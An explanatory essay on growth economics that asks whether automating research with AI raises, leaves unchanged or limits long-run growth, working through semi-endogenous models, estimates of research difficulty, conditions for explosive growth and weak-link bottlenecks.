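# Can AI stagnate economic growth? Models in which automated discovery coexists with slowing growth

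## How growth models link research to economic growth

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces, and economists usually measure it per person. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Growth theorists attribute much of the gain over such a long period to new ideas, such as a better seed or a spreadsheet program, and treat research as the activity that produces them.

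AI systems now do some of that research and make discoveries. In several economic models, this doesn't speed up growth, although many forecasters conclude that it must. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, showed that growth need not explode even when machines automate the production of ideas, because a few essential tasks that are hard to improve can limit overall growth. In a footnote, they added that AI could slow growth or even end it if some steps of innovation still need people and AI weakens the incentive to pay for them.

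### What counts as stagnation

People who write about AI and stagnation can mean three different things. AI may leave growth unchanged, so that an economy that grew at 2% a year before AI still grows at 2% decades later. Growth may slow despite AI, falling from 2% to 1.5% when it would have fallen to 1% without AI. Or growth may slow because of AI, falling to 1.5% when it would otherwise have stayed at 2%. The 1.5% alone is not enough to tell whether AI helped or hurt. Economists use models to work out how the economy would have grown without AI.

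Growth models distinguish level effects from growth effects. A level effect makes an economy richer once, while a growth effect permanently changes how fast it grows. Suppose a new tool raises output by 10% and then brings no further gains. Growth rises for a while and then returns to its old rate of 2%, but people stay 10% richer than they would have been. If the tool instead lifts growth permanently from 2% to 2.5%, people are about 63% richer after a century, and the gap keeps widening. So AI could be worth an enormous amount of money and still leave long-run growth unchanged.

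### Why ideas raise output per person

Ideas differ from other goods because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists call this nonrivalry, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for working out what it means for growth. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) gives the example of using computers to make workers more productive. A million workers need a million computers, but the spreadsheet program they all use only has to be written once.

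A manufacturer can double its output by building an identical factory and staffing it with the same number of equally good workers. Both factories can use the same design, so doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output. If the manufacturer also improves the design, output more than doubles. Growth theorists call this increasing returns.

A worker's income depends on the number of machines per worker but on the total stock of ideas, because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Ideas can't be counted directly, so economists commonly choose a unit in which a 1% larger stock means 1% more output per person. If the share of people in research is fixed, output per person then grows exactly as fast as the stock of ideas, so a growth model has to explain how fast that stock grows.

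### The ideas production function

Jones answers with one equation, the ideas production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas. The left side is its percentage growth, so an "idea" here means an improvement of a given percentage. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles discoveries if λ = 1, but raises them by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

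The exponent β (beta) measures how fast research gets harder as ideas accumulate. With β = 1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth that the same researchers achieve. With β = 3.1, which is close to estimates for the whole US economy, doubling it cuts their growth to less than an eighth.

Many papers write the same equation in terms of φ (phi), which equals 1 − β, and this causes some confusion about where the threshold lies. A given percentage improvement gets harder to find whenever φ is below 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain a constant percentage growth rate. When φ is below 0, even an absolute improvement of fixed size gets harder to find.

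The equation fixes the rate at which ideas can grow in the long run. Look for a balanced growth path, a state in which the main quantities all grow at constant rates. If the left side is constant, the right side must be constant too. But R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of ideas. For the two to cancel,

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A.

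Research effort can outgrow the population for a time, as a larger share of people become researchers, but that share cannot pass 100%. In the long run R grows at the rate of population growth, n. Hence

long-run growth rate of A = λn/β.

If λ = 1, population grows 1% a year and β = 3.1, then ideas, and with them output per person, grow at 1%/3.1, or about 0.32% a year. At that rate incomes take roughly 215 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. Here n is the population growth rate of all the countries that produce ideas, taken together, because a country such as Luxembourg also uses ideas from abroad.

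Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only around a fifth of the 2% annual growth the United States has had since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of effort going into research worldwide. These are all level effects, which raise income but cannot sustain growth indefinitely. For example, if each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone gets 20 years of it, researchers are more productive by a fixed amount, but they do not keep improving from one generation to the next. For schooling to drive growth forever, a child whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour in class, and there is essentially no evidence of that. Once these sources run out, only the contribution of population growth remains. Jones puts it at 0.3% a year instead of 2%, which he calls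 "an enormous slowdown" (quoted in Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*). This is the path the economy would follow without AI.

### Romer's case and Jones's case

Romer's 1990 model corresponds to β = 0, meaning that research never gets harder. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth indefinitely. Adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate (a growth effect), and doubling their number doubles it if λ = 1.

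Economists call Jones's models, in which β is above zero, semi-endogenous. Growth still comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its size. Suppose research effort doubles once, on top of its usual 1% growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth jumps from 0.32% to 0.65% a year. Ideas then accumulate faster, which makes research get harder faster, and growth eventually falls back to 0.32%. The stock of ideas ends up about 25% larger than it would have been without the doubling (2 to the power 1/3.1).

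By Jones's formula for the speed of adjustment, growth takes about 41 years to lose half of its extra pace. Someone who watched only the first decade or two after such a jump would probably mistake the faster growth for a permanent change. If AI worked like a single doubling of research effort, it would permanently double growth in Romer's model but leave long-run growth unchanged in Jones's.

### The evidence on β and λ

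*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether β is zero. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the research effort that produced it. If β = 0 and λ = 1, this ratio should stay constant over time.

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the growth of ideas in the US economy as a whole by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. They measured research effort by dividing national spending on "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Most of this spending is on research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films.

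Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effective research effort rose 23-fold. With β = 0 and λ = 1, growth should have risen 23-fold as well. Instead, it fell by somewhat less than half, so research productivity dropped by a factor of 41. Most of that factor reflects the rise in effort, so the decline would still be very large even if the growth figures were somewhat off.

Research productivity in these data falls by about 5.3% a year, so it halves every 13 years, and the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. Almeida and colleagues give the interval as 18 years, but the working paper gives 13, which follows from the 5.3%. The estimate of β comes from the same data. Research productivity falls by about 5% a year while ideas grow by about 1.5%, so β is a bit above 3. The working paper reports 3.4, and the published article reports φ = −2.1, which makes β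 3.1.

A good objection to this is that the economy may keep adding new product lines, each with a constant number of researchers and a constant rate of progress. Total research would then rise sharply even though progress got no harder within any line. Bloom and colleagues checked this by studying individual lines. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do it as in the early 1970s. The crop data mostly show the same pattern, with estimates of β for corn as high as 7.2, though one of the two measures for cotton moved the other way. Among US listed companies, research productivity fell by 9% or 10% a year on average. Figures published by the OECD put the decline at 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% in China.

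Chips also show that research productivity can fall quickly even when β is low. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy at large, although β for chips is only 0.2, the lowest of the positive estimates. Each 1% of progress lowered research productivity by only 0.2%, but chip density grew by 35% a year, so the total fall was large.

The weakness in this work is that Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in these calculations instead of estimating it. This matters less for long-run growth than it might seem, because the forecast depends on the ratio λ/β. With λ = 3/4, the estimate of β drops to about 2, and the ratio stays close to a third.

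The distinction between β and λ matters a lot for explaining *why* research productivity fell. Steady growth alongside rapidly rising research effort is consistent with ideas getting harder to find. It is equally consistent with β = 0 and λ close to zero, in which case ideas are as plentiful as ever but extra researchers add almost nothing. Data on total effort and growth can't distinguish between these explanations without estimates of both exponents.

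Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, found that US firms with a larger stock of knowledge produce more new knowledge, and that the highest research productivity among firms has been rising over time. Almeida and colleagues report that Klüppel and Knott's estimates of φ range from 1.02 to 1.24, so β is slightly negative and research gets easier as ideas accumulate. Their estimate of λ is −0.1, which, taken literally, means that doubling the number of researchers would cut discovery by about 7%.

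Klüppel and Knott accept that research productivity across the economy has declined, but they dispute the cause. They suspect that companies do too much research relative to development, outsource more of it to universities, and manage what stays in-house worse than before. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) also disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. Separate evidence suggests that faster obsolescence, not harder research, slowed growth.

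A negative λ is hard to believe for a whole economy, since it would mean that laying off scientists speeds up science. It more likely reflects how large research departments work. A firm may well profit from its own stock of knowledge while its industry's problems get harder, so the firm estimates need not contradict the chip and crop data. Those data seem the better guide to β, because transistor counts and crop yields are physical quantities and the research behind them is fairly easy to identify. The dissenters' point still matters for AI, since if extra researchers add little because of how firms organise their work, extra artificial researchers in the same firms may add little as well.

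### What happens when the population shrinks

All the long-run results for β above zero assumed a growing population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if the population shrinks instead. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, but in the United Nations figures he used, high-income countries averaged 1.7, as did China.

If the population keeps shrinking, living standards level off at an upper limit, even in Romer's case, because the total amount of future research is finite. For example, if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever and λ = 1, all future research adds up to what today's researchers would do in 100 years. With a constant population and β above zero, growth also fades towards zero, but the stock of ideas has no upper limit.

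How high the ceiling sits depends on β. Start from growth of 1% a year. In Romer's case the remaining century's worth of research lifts income to about 2.7 times today's level. In the semi-endogenous case the same effort runs into harder and harder problems, and Jones's formula,

final A / current A = (1 + β × current growth rate / (λ × rate of population decline))^(1/β),

gives a ceiling only 60% to 90% above today's income. The low end has λ = 1 and β = 3, the high end λ = 3/4 and β = 2. At the low end, growth falls from 1% to about 0.28% a year after 50 years and 0.13% after 100.

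Growth never quite reaches zero in Jones's model. The 85 to 250 years that Almeida and colleagues cite as Jones's estimate of when growth would stop are the time ideas take to get halfway to the ceiling. Those figures also seem to be based on a population decline slower than 1%. With a 1% decline, Jones's formula puts the halfway point at about 49 to 73 years in the semi-endogenous case. The printed 85 to 133 years match a decline of 0.5%.

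Governments could try to raise birth rates, and in a second part of the paper Jones lets people choose how many children to have. In his calibration, once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even a planner who wants the best for every generation will eventually let the population shrink, because by then there is so much knowledge relative to people that one more person's ideas would be worth almost nothing.

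Jones presents this as a possibility and not a forecast, and he names AI as one way out because machines might add enough to the production of ideas for living standards to keep rising while the population falls. In the equation, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth of 2% a year requires research effort to grow by 6.2% a year indefinitely. If the human population shrinks by 1% a year, AI has to raise research effort per person by about 7.2% a year, doubling it roughly every ten years. A single large improvement would only postpone the slowdown.

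## When automating research raises growth and when it does not

The number of human researchers can't outgrow the population forever, but the stock of machines that do research can grow as fast as the economy can pay for it. Better ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more research machines, and those machines find more ideas. How much this feedback adds to growth depends on the share of research that machines do and on how quickly research gets harder.

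### Growth when machines do part of the research

Jones works through the simplest case. Research consists of many tasks, and machines do a share a of them while people do the rest. Research effort combines K, the stock of machines, with L, the number of people:

R = K^a × L^(1−a)

If machines do 70% of the tasks, 1% more machines raise research effort by 0.7%.

To see how fast K grows, suppose that people make all the ordinary goods, so that output is A × L, and that the economy invests a fixed share of it. In the long run, the stock of machines then grows in step with output. Putting A × L in place of K, with λ = 1, gives (apart from a constant)

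growth rate of A = (A × L)^a × L^(1−a) × A^(−β) = L × A^(−(β − a)).

This is the ideas production function again, with β − a where β used to be. Each new idea still makes research harder, but it also makes the economy richer and so pays for more research machines. The long-run growth rate follows by the same steps as before:

long-run growth rate of A = n/(β − a).

With population growth of 1% a year, this comes to:

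| Share of research that machines do | Growth at β = 3.1 | Growth at β = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 0.36% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.38% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 0.40% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 0.42% | growth explodes |
| 100% | 0.48% | growth explodes |

At β = 3.1, automating 70% of research raises growth from 0.32% to 0.42% a year, so incomes double in about 166 years instead of 215. This is a growth effect because it lasts, but it is very small. At β = 0.66, growth n/(β − a) rises without limit as a approaches 66%, well before research is fully automated, because the extra machines almost cancel the rising difficulty of research.

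Jones uses β = 2/3 to illustrate how an explosion could happen with only two-thirds of research automated. The mathematics is right, but estimates of β for the US economy are about 3. Machines can't do more than 100% of research, so any β above 1 rules out an explosion by this route.

The historical record is also evidence against the low value, β = 0.66. Jones points out that computers, lasers, DNA sequencing machines and the internet have been automating research for a century or so, yet US growth has not risen. If machines took over 30% of research in that time, growth should have nearly doubled at β = 0.66, but risen by only 0.04 percentage points at β = 3.1, too little to notice in the data. This evidence isn't decisive because, as Jones says, growth might have slowed without those tools.

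The result also does not depend on λ = 1. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) let λ vary and find that fully automating research raises long-run growth from λn/β to λn/(β − λ). If λ/β is 1/3, growth rises from n/3 to n/2. They conclude that automating research alone has ambiguous effects, whereas automating the production of goods would speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

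### One-off and continuing automation

The table compares economies with different but constant automated shares. The effect of a one-off rise in that share on long-run growth depends on how easily machine tasks can substitute for human ones. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Aghion and colleagues show that when the elasticity is below 1, because research tasks complement one another, a one-off rise has only a level effect.

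Continuing automation can do more. Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effort behind each task keeps rising even if nobody new joins. In Aghion and colleagues' model, long-run growth becomes

(g + n)/β,

where g is how much more effective researchers become each year through this concentration. With β = 0.66, n = 1% and g = 1%, growth is about 3% a year, twice what it would be without automation. Machines never quite finish taking over research, and growth neither fades nor explodes.

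With β = 3.1, growth can't exceed 0.48%, the rate under full automation, however fast machines take over the remaining tasks. This formula would give 0.65% for the same g, but it holds only while machines stay plentiful relative to researchers. Machines per researcher grow only as fast as output per person, so at 0.65% a year they would grow more slowly than the researchers' effectiveness and become the scarce input.

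That ceiling depends on the assumptions that people still make all the goods and that a given sum of money always buys the same amount of machine research. The main arguments for explosive growth drop one or both of these assumptions.

### How large a temporary burst could be

Even if the long-run growth rate is low, AI could bring some years of very fast growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years.

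Suppose AI raises research effort tenfold and keeps it there in an economy growing at 2% a year. With λ = 1, growth jumps to 20%. With β = 3.1, the easier discoveries run out so fast that growth halves in under two years, falls to 2.8% after ten, and is below 2% after fifteen. After ten years, incomes are 1.9 times their starting level, compared with about 1.2 times if research effort had never risen.

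Someone living through this would see a lifetime's worth of progress in a decade, and then stagnation. Trammell and Korinek add that the burst might still change growth permanently in practice, if its discoveries include machines that can do all the work of producing goods.

### Could AI research have a different β or λ?

All the estimates of β and λ come from research done by people. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might do better. Spending more on human researchers adds separate brains that communicate slowly, while spending more on AI can buy one larger, better-connected system, which would raise λ. Ideas may also get harder to find partly because a human brain can only consider small combinations of existing ideas at once. A large AI model might not have this limit, which would lower β.

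Ekerdt and Wu, whom Trammell and Korinek cite, find that the average ability of researchers declined as research employed a larger share of the population. AI developers can avoid this by running many copies of their best model. Adjusting for the decline, Ekerdt and Wu put λ/β at about 3/5. With population growth of 1%, full automation of research would then lift growth from 0.6% to 1.5% a year. That gain is much bigger than before, but growth would still explode only if λ/β were above 1.

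Research may, however, need information that only comes from people and firms using a technology. Even a million brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce data. Some experiments also have to be done in sequence, however many researchers are available. In growth models with a hard limit of this kind, AI brings the economy to its maximum growth rate sooner but doesn't raise the maximum. Trammell notes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that work on AI and growth has almost always used the semi-endogenous model instead. In that model, the main obstacle to faster growth is a shortage of research effort. Because AI would relieve that shortage, the choice of model favours the conclusion that AI will speed up growth.

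### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

Complete automation of goods production leads to Type I. Machines then do all the work, so output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines. If the economy invests a share s of output and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, K grows at the rate sA − d, and output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of A. Suppose the economy invests 20% of output, loses 5% of its machines a year and starts with A = 0.35, so each dollar of machines produces 35 cents of output a year. If new ideas raise A by a steady 2% a year, output growth starts at 4% a year and reaches about 16% after 50 years and nearly 50% after a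 century.

For Type II, the growth rate of ideas has to rise with the stock of ideas itself. The simplest such equation is

growth rate of A = c × A^x, with c and x above zero.

Its solution reaches infinity after 1/(x × current growth rate) years. With growth of 2% today and x = 0.5, that is 100 years. Growth would be 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. Fully automating research has this effect if β is below 1 (again with λ = 1). The formula n/(β − a) gives the same threshold when a = 1.

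Aghion and colleagues also show that a Type II explosion doesn't require complete automation of anything. Let machines do a share α of goods production as well as a share a of research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 in both. Better ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again. Once this has played out, 1% more ideas mean 1/(1 − α)% more machines. The condition for an explosion becomes

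a/(1 − α) > β.

A step in the published proof was wrong, but the condition still holds. According to Jones's corrected copy, Trammell found the error and supplied a valid proof. The copy also links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

If all research is automated and α = 1/3, close to capital's present share of income, the left side is 1.5, well short of 3.1. For it to reach 3.1, machines would also need a share of about 68% in goods production.

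Many futurists instead describe an AI that improves itself first and transforms the economy afterwards. Aghion and colleagues model this with the same explosive equation, applied only to cognitive ability. If physical tasks are essential and stay hard to improve, even unlimited intelligence may do little to raise output directly. The AI would have to find ways to make those tasks more productive, and natural laws may limit how far that can go.

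Aghion and colleagues also object that good ideas may run out, which bears directly on β. Research gets harder partly because each generation of researchers has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid this problem. But if the best discoveries come first, AI would only improve the fishermen and "would not change what is in the pond". The estimates of β don't separate these two causes, so we can't use them to work out how much of the 3.1 would remain for an AI researcher.

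Jones considers the case where there is a best possible idea, which an economy on a Type II path would find at a finite date. A would then stop growing. If machines did all the work by that time, adding more machines could still keep output growing at a constant rate. So even taken at face value, the mathematics needn't lead to infinite income.

### Labour that investment can increase

In the models with human workers, population limits growth because investing output cannot produce more people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to replace workers across most tasks would remove this limit, because investment could then increase the supply of labour as it does the supply of machinery.

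This matters because of increasing returns. Once the economy can invest in workers as well as in machines and ideas, output rises more than in proportion to the investment, and the larger output pays for a still larger expansion in the next round. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition

α + λ/β > 1,

where α is now the weight in production of everything investment can increase, AI workers included. It is the condition from the previous section with research fully automated. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 0.32 for λ/β, they get a threshold of 0.68 for α. Capital's share is about a third today, so AI would have to take over roughly half of what labour contributes.

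If machines do all the work in goods production, β hardly matters. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), find that sufficient automation of final production leads to explosive growth for any finite values of the research parameters. This is the main reason why automating research and automating the economy have such different effects. Once machines make the goods, capital accumulation alone can sustain growth, and new ideas add to it. Until then, a β of about 3 limits what even unlimited research labour can achieve.

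Natural resources could limit growth, since investment can't create more land, but Trammell and Korinek point out that resources account for less than 5% of output. In their model with a fixed 5% share for resources, growth no longer explodes, but full automation of production still raises it more than tenfold. They also consider a stricter case in which resources become indispensable and only new technology can stretch them. In that case, if λ is below β, growth eventually slows even when production and research are both fully automated, but only after a long period of acceleration.

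Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast an economy could grow without new ideas. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Just by building more AI workers and equipment, an economy that saves at least 20% of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year, which is how they define explosive growth.

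This calculation is less convincing than the one about increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the US economy imply about $424,000 of capital per worker. Their model gives labour a weight of 70% and capital 30%. If the economy divides its investment in the same proportions, each new AI worker gets only about $6,400 of equipment. That may be enough for a programmer, but hardly for whatever replaces a builder or a nurse, and the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate, partly because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

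### Feedback between software, hardware and general technology

The strongest case for a growth explosion that starts in research assumes that a given sum buys more machine research over time, rather than a fixed amount. Chips are getting better and AI software more efficient much faster than the economy grows, and AI now helps to improve both. On this view, the explosion could start before machines take over most of the economy.

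λ/β appears to be much higher in semiconductors and AI software than in the whole economy, where it is about 1/3. Trammell and Korinek note that the research workforce in semiconductors has grown only a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which implies a λ/β of about 5. The computing power that AI software needs for a given task has roughly halved each year, so its efficiency has grown a little faster than the number of AI researchers, which implies a λ/β above 1.

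Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. They identify two reinforcing channels, a technological one in which fields improve each other's research tools and an economic one in which higher output finances more research. Growth explodes if the two channels together overcome diminishing returns.

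A simplified version with three fields (software, chips and general technology) shows how this comparison works. Imagine that the amount of AI research labour rises by 1% and follow the effects around the loop:

1. In a field where machines do a share a of the research, research effort rises by a%.
2. The field's technology ends up higher by a × λ/β percent. This already includes the diminishing returns, because a large β makes the ratio small.
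3. All three improvements create more AI research labour. Better software runs more virtual researchers on each chip, better chips provide more computing power per dollar, and better general technology raises output, which pays for more chips.
4. Adding up a × λ/β over the three fields gives the total increase that comes back from the original 1%.

Growth settles at a steady rate if the sum is below 1, because each trip around the loop adds less than the last, and explodes if the sum is above 1, because each trip adds more. If general technology is the only field, the condition for explosive growth reduces to a > β/λ, the threshold in the simple model.

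Suppose machines do all software research but only 5% of research elsewhere. With Trammell and Korinek's figures, chips contribute 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the sum, and general technology contributes 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.02. Software then needs a λ/β of only about 0.73 for growth to explode, compared with 1 on its own. A λ/β of 0.8 is therefore enough, since it brings the sum to 1.07, but 0.7 brings it only to 0.97.

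These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Davidson and colleagues run their own simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, with the same pattern of automation (all of software research and 5% in other sectors). It reaches a singularity within six years.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier and purely qualitative piece from the research organisation Forethought, gives odds for the individual feedback loops: about 50% that software improvement alone would keep AI progress accelerating, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements about the pace of AI progress, not about growth in people's incomes.

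Plausible values are close enough to the threshold that errors in the estimates could change the conclusion. The software figure is calculated as if researchers produced all of the progress, although they also had far more computing power for experiments every year. If computing power produced part of the progress, the true λ/β for software could easily be below 0.73. The chip figure of 5 is also too high if chipmakers benefited from advances in other industries, as they surely did.

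Software can also improve explosively while incomes barely rise. In the three-field version, with machines doing 5% of general research, 1% more AI research labour raises general technology by less than 0.02%. Raising economy-wide productivity by 10% would take about 300 times as much AI research labour, and doubling it would take roughly a billion billion times as much. The equations still produce infinite income, but only because they allow AI research labour to become infinite first. Any physical limit on software or chips would stop this growth long before most people noticed it in their pay, unless machines took over much more than 5% of general research.

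How fast the automated share rises therefore matters more than the loop itself. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. Others expect bottlenecks to limit growth more. Almeida and colleagues simulated three ways in which AI could affect the production of ideas and got explosive growth only under very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model automation that speeds itself up in both goods production and research, but assume that tasks complement one another. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

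## Tasks that cannot be automated as a brake on growth

Most products take many different tasks to make, and doing one of them extremely well rarely makes up for doing another badly. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because its O-rings, which were rubber seals, had turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development. Economists now use the term "weak link" for an essential task that limits the whole. If AI improves most tasks enormously but leaves a few unchanged, those few determine how much the economy can produce.

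### What a free task is worth

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite amounts of all the others leave output finite. The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to follow. Output Y then depends on the amount of each task (Y₁, Y₂ and so on) and its weight (w₁, w₂ and so on) like this:

1/Y = w₁/Y₁ + w₂/Y₂ + …

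This works like a journey in several stages, where the times add up. An infinitely fast train on a stage that took 2% of the time shortens the journey by only 2%. In a competitive market, each task's share of the total on the right equals its share of costs, s. If the task becomes free and unlimited, its term drops to zero, the total shrinks to 1 − s of what it was, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any σ below 1, the same steps give

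new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the economy about 2% richer, and free tasks worth half of all costs would double output. Both are level effects, and their size depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Free tasks worth 2% of costs | Worth a third | Worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
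| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +700% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, makes up a third of GDP. If all of it were done for free, output would rise by just under a fifth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports a similar calculation from a newer article by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which fits σ = 0.2.

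These gains are so small partly because the formula holds the output of all the other tasks fixed, even though the people and equipment that used to do the free tasks could move to the remaining ones. If they all moved and were equally productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). At σ = 0.5, free tasks that used to make up half of costs would then quadruple output instead of doubling it. In the 19% example, output would more than double. A former accountant may not make a good electrician, so the true gain is probably in between, but 19% seems much too low for a change that frees half the economy's resources.

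### Weak links in research

Aghion and colleagues build research effort out of complementary tasks in the same way. Machines do a share a of the tasks and L researchers do the rest. As machines become plentiful, their tasks stop holding anything back, and research effort approaches

R = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

This version lets researchers move to the tasks that machines can't do. If machines take over half of the tasks that people still perform, research effort R rises fourfold at σ = 0.5. With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and population growth of 1%, the growth of ideas rises from 0.32% to about 1.3% a year. But once the automated share a stops rising, R can only grow as fast as the number of researchers, and the growth of ideas falls back to 0.32%. The stock of ideas ends up about 56% larger than it would have been without the added automation. So if some research tasks always need people and the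 automated share stays constant, even unlimited machine research doesn't change long-run growth.

If machines keep taking over tasks, growth stays higher, as in the earlier formula (g + n)/β. The term g is the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. If σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year therefore gives g = 2%, as long as machines remain plentiful.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who wrote the earlier paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, works out how weak links affect a laboratory with a fixed budget. Salaries take about two-thirds of research spending, and machines, materials and buildings take the rest. If everything in that remaining third became infinitely productive, the laboratory would make progress 2.25 times as fast at σ = 0.5. But AI can't replace a particle accelerator. If it can do only half of the non-human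 tasks, progress is 1.44 times as fast, however intelligent the AI becomes.

AI has to take over work from people to achieve more than this. With unlimited machine productivity, progress is 4 times as fast if machines take over a quarter of the research tasks people now do, and 225 times as fast if they take over 90%. Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative once it speeds up progress tenfold. However intelligent machines become, they cannot reach that threshold until they have taken over about half of the human tasks. To reach it at 60%, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, and at 80% only about 10 times. The effect of AI will therefore vary widely between fields. An AI that reasons brilliantly could transform pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but do much less for drug development, where many steps are experiments.

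Benjamin Jones's choice of σ = 0.5 draws on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. σ was below 1 in all of them and about 0.5 in the typical field. The study compared researchers in teams, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Experience with computers also suggests that σ is low. Jones would need a lifetime to do the matrix calculation behind one large statistical analysis by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced millions of times faster.

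Weak links limit the gains from automation first in research and then in the economy that uses its results, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Suppose productivity rises tenfold in industries that make up half of all costs and doesn't change in the other half. At σ = 0.5, total output rises by a factor of only 1.8. Jones's multiples describe the initial speed-up, part of which fades as research gets harder if β is above zero.

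### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti measured how weak links have shaped growth since 1950 and used the results to simulate the future. In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people:

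productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Productivity here means total factor productivity. The baseline is the rate of productivity growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources, such as better products. The capital share is the part of income that goes to owners of machines and other capital, and it averages 35%.

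Official statistics show how fast productivity grew (1.2% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023), but not when machines took over which tasks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool listed essential tasks for each sector, including only tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period. It then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They automated an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

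The productivity of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation alone should have raised it by 1.7%/(1 − σ), or 2.4% a year at σ = 0.3, because workers could concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. That leaves about −0.1% a year for the baseline. Nearly all productivity growth must therefore have come from machines improving faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

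A baseline near zero is consistent with people being better educated today than in 1950, because the official figures already take out the effect of education. Jones and Tonetti also suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

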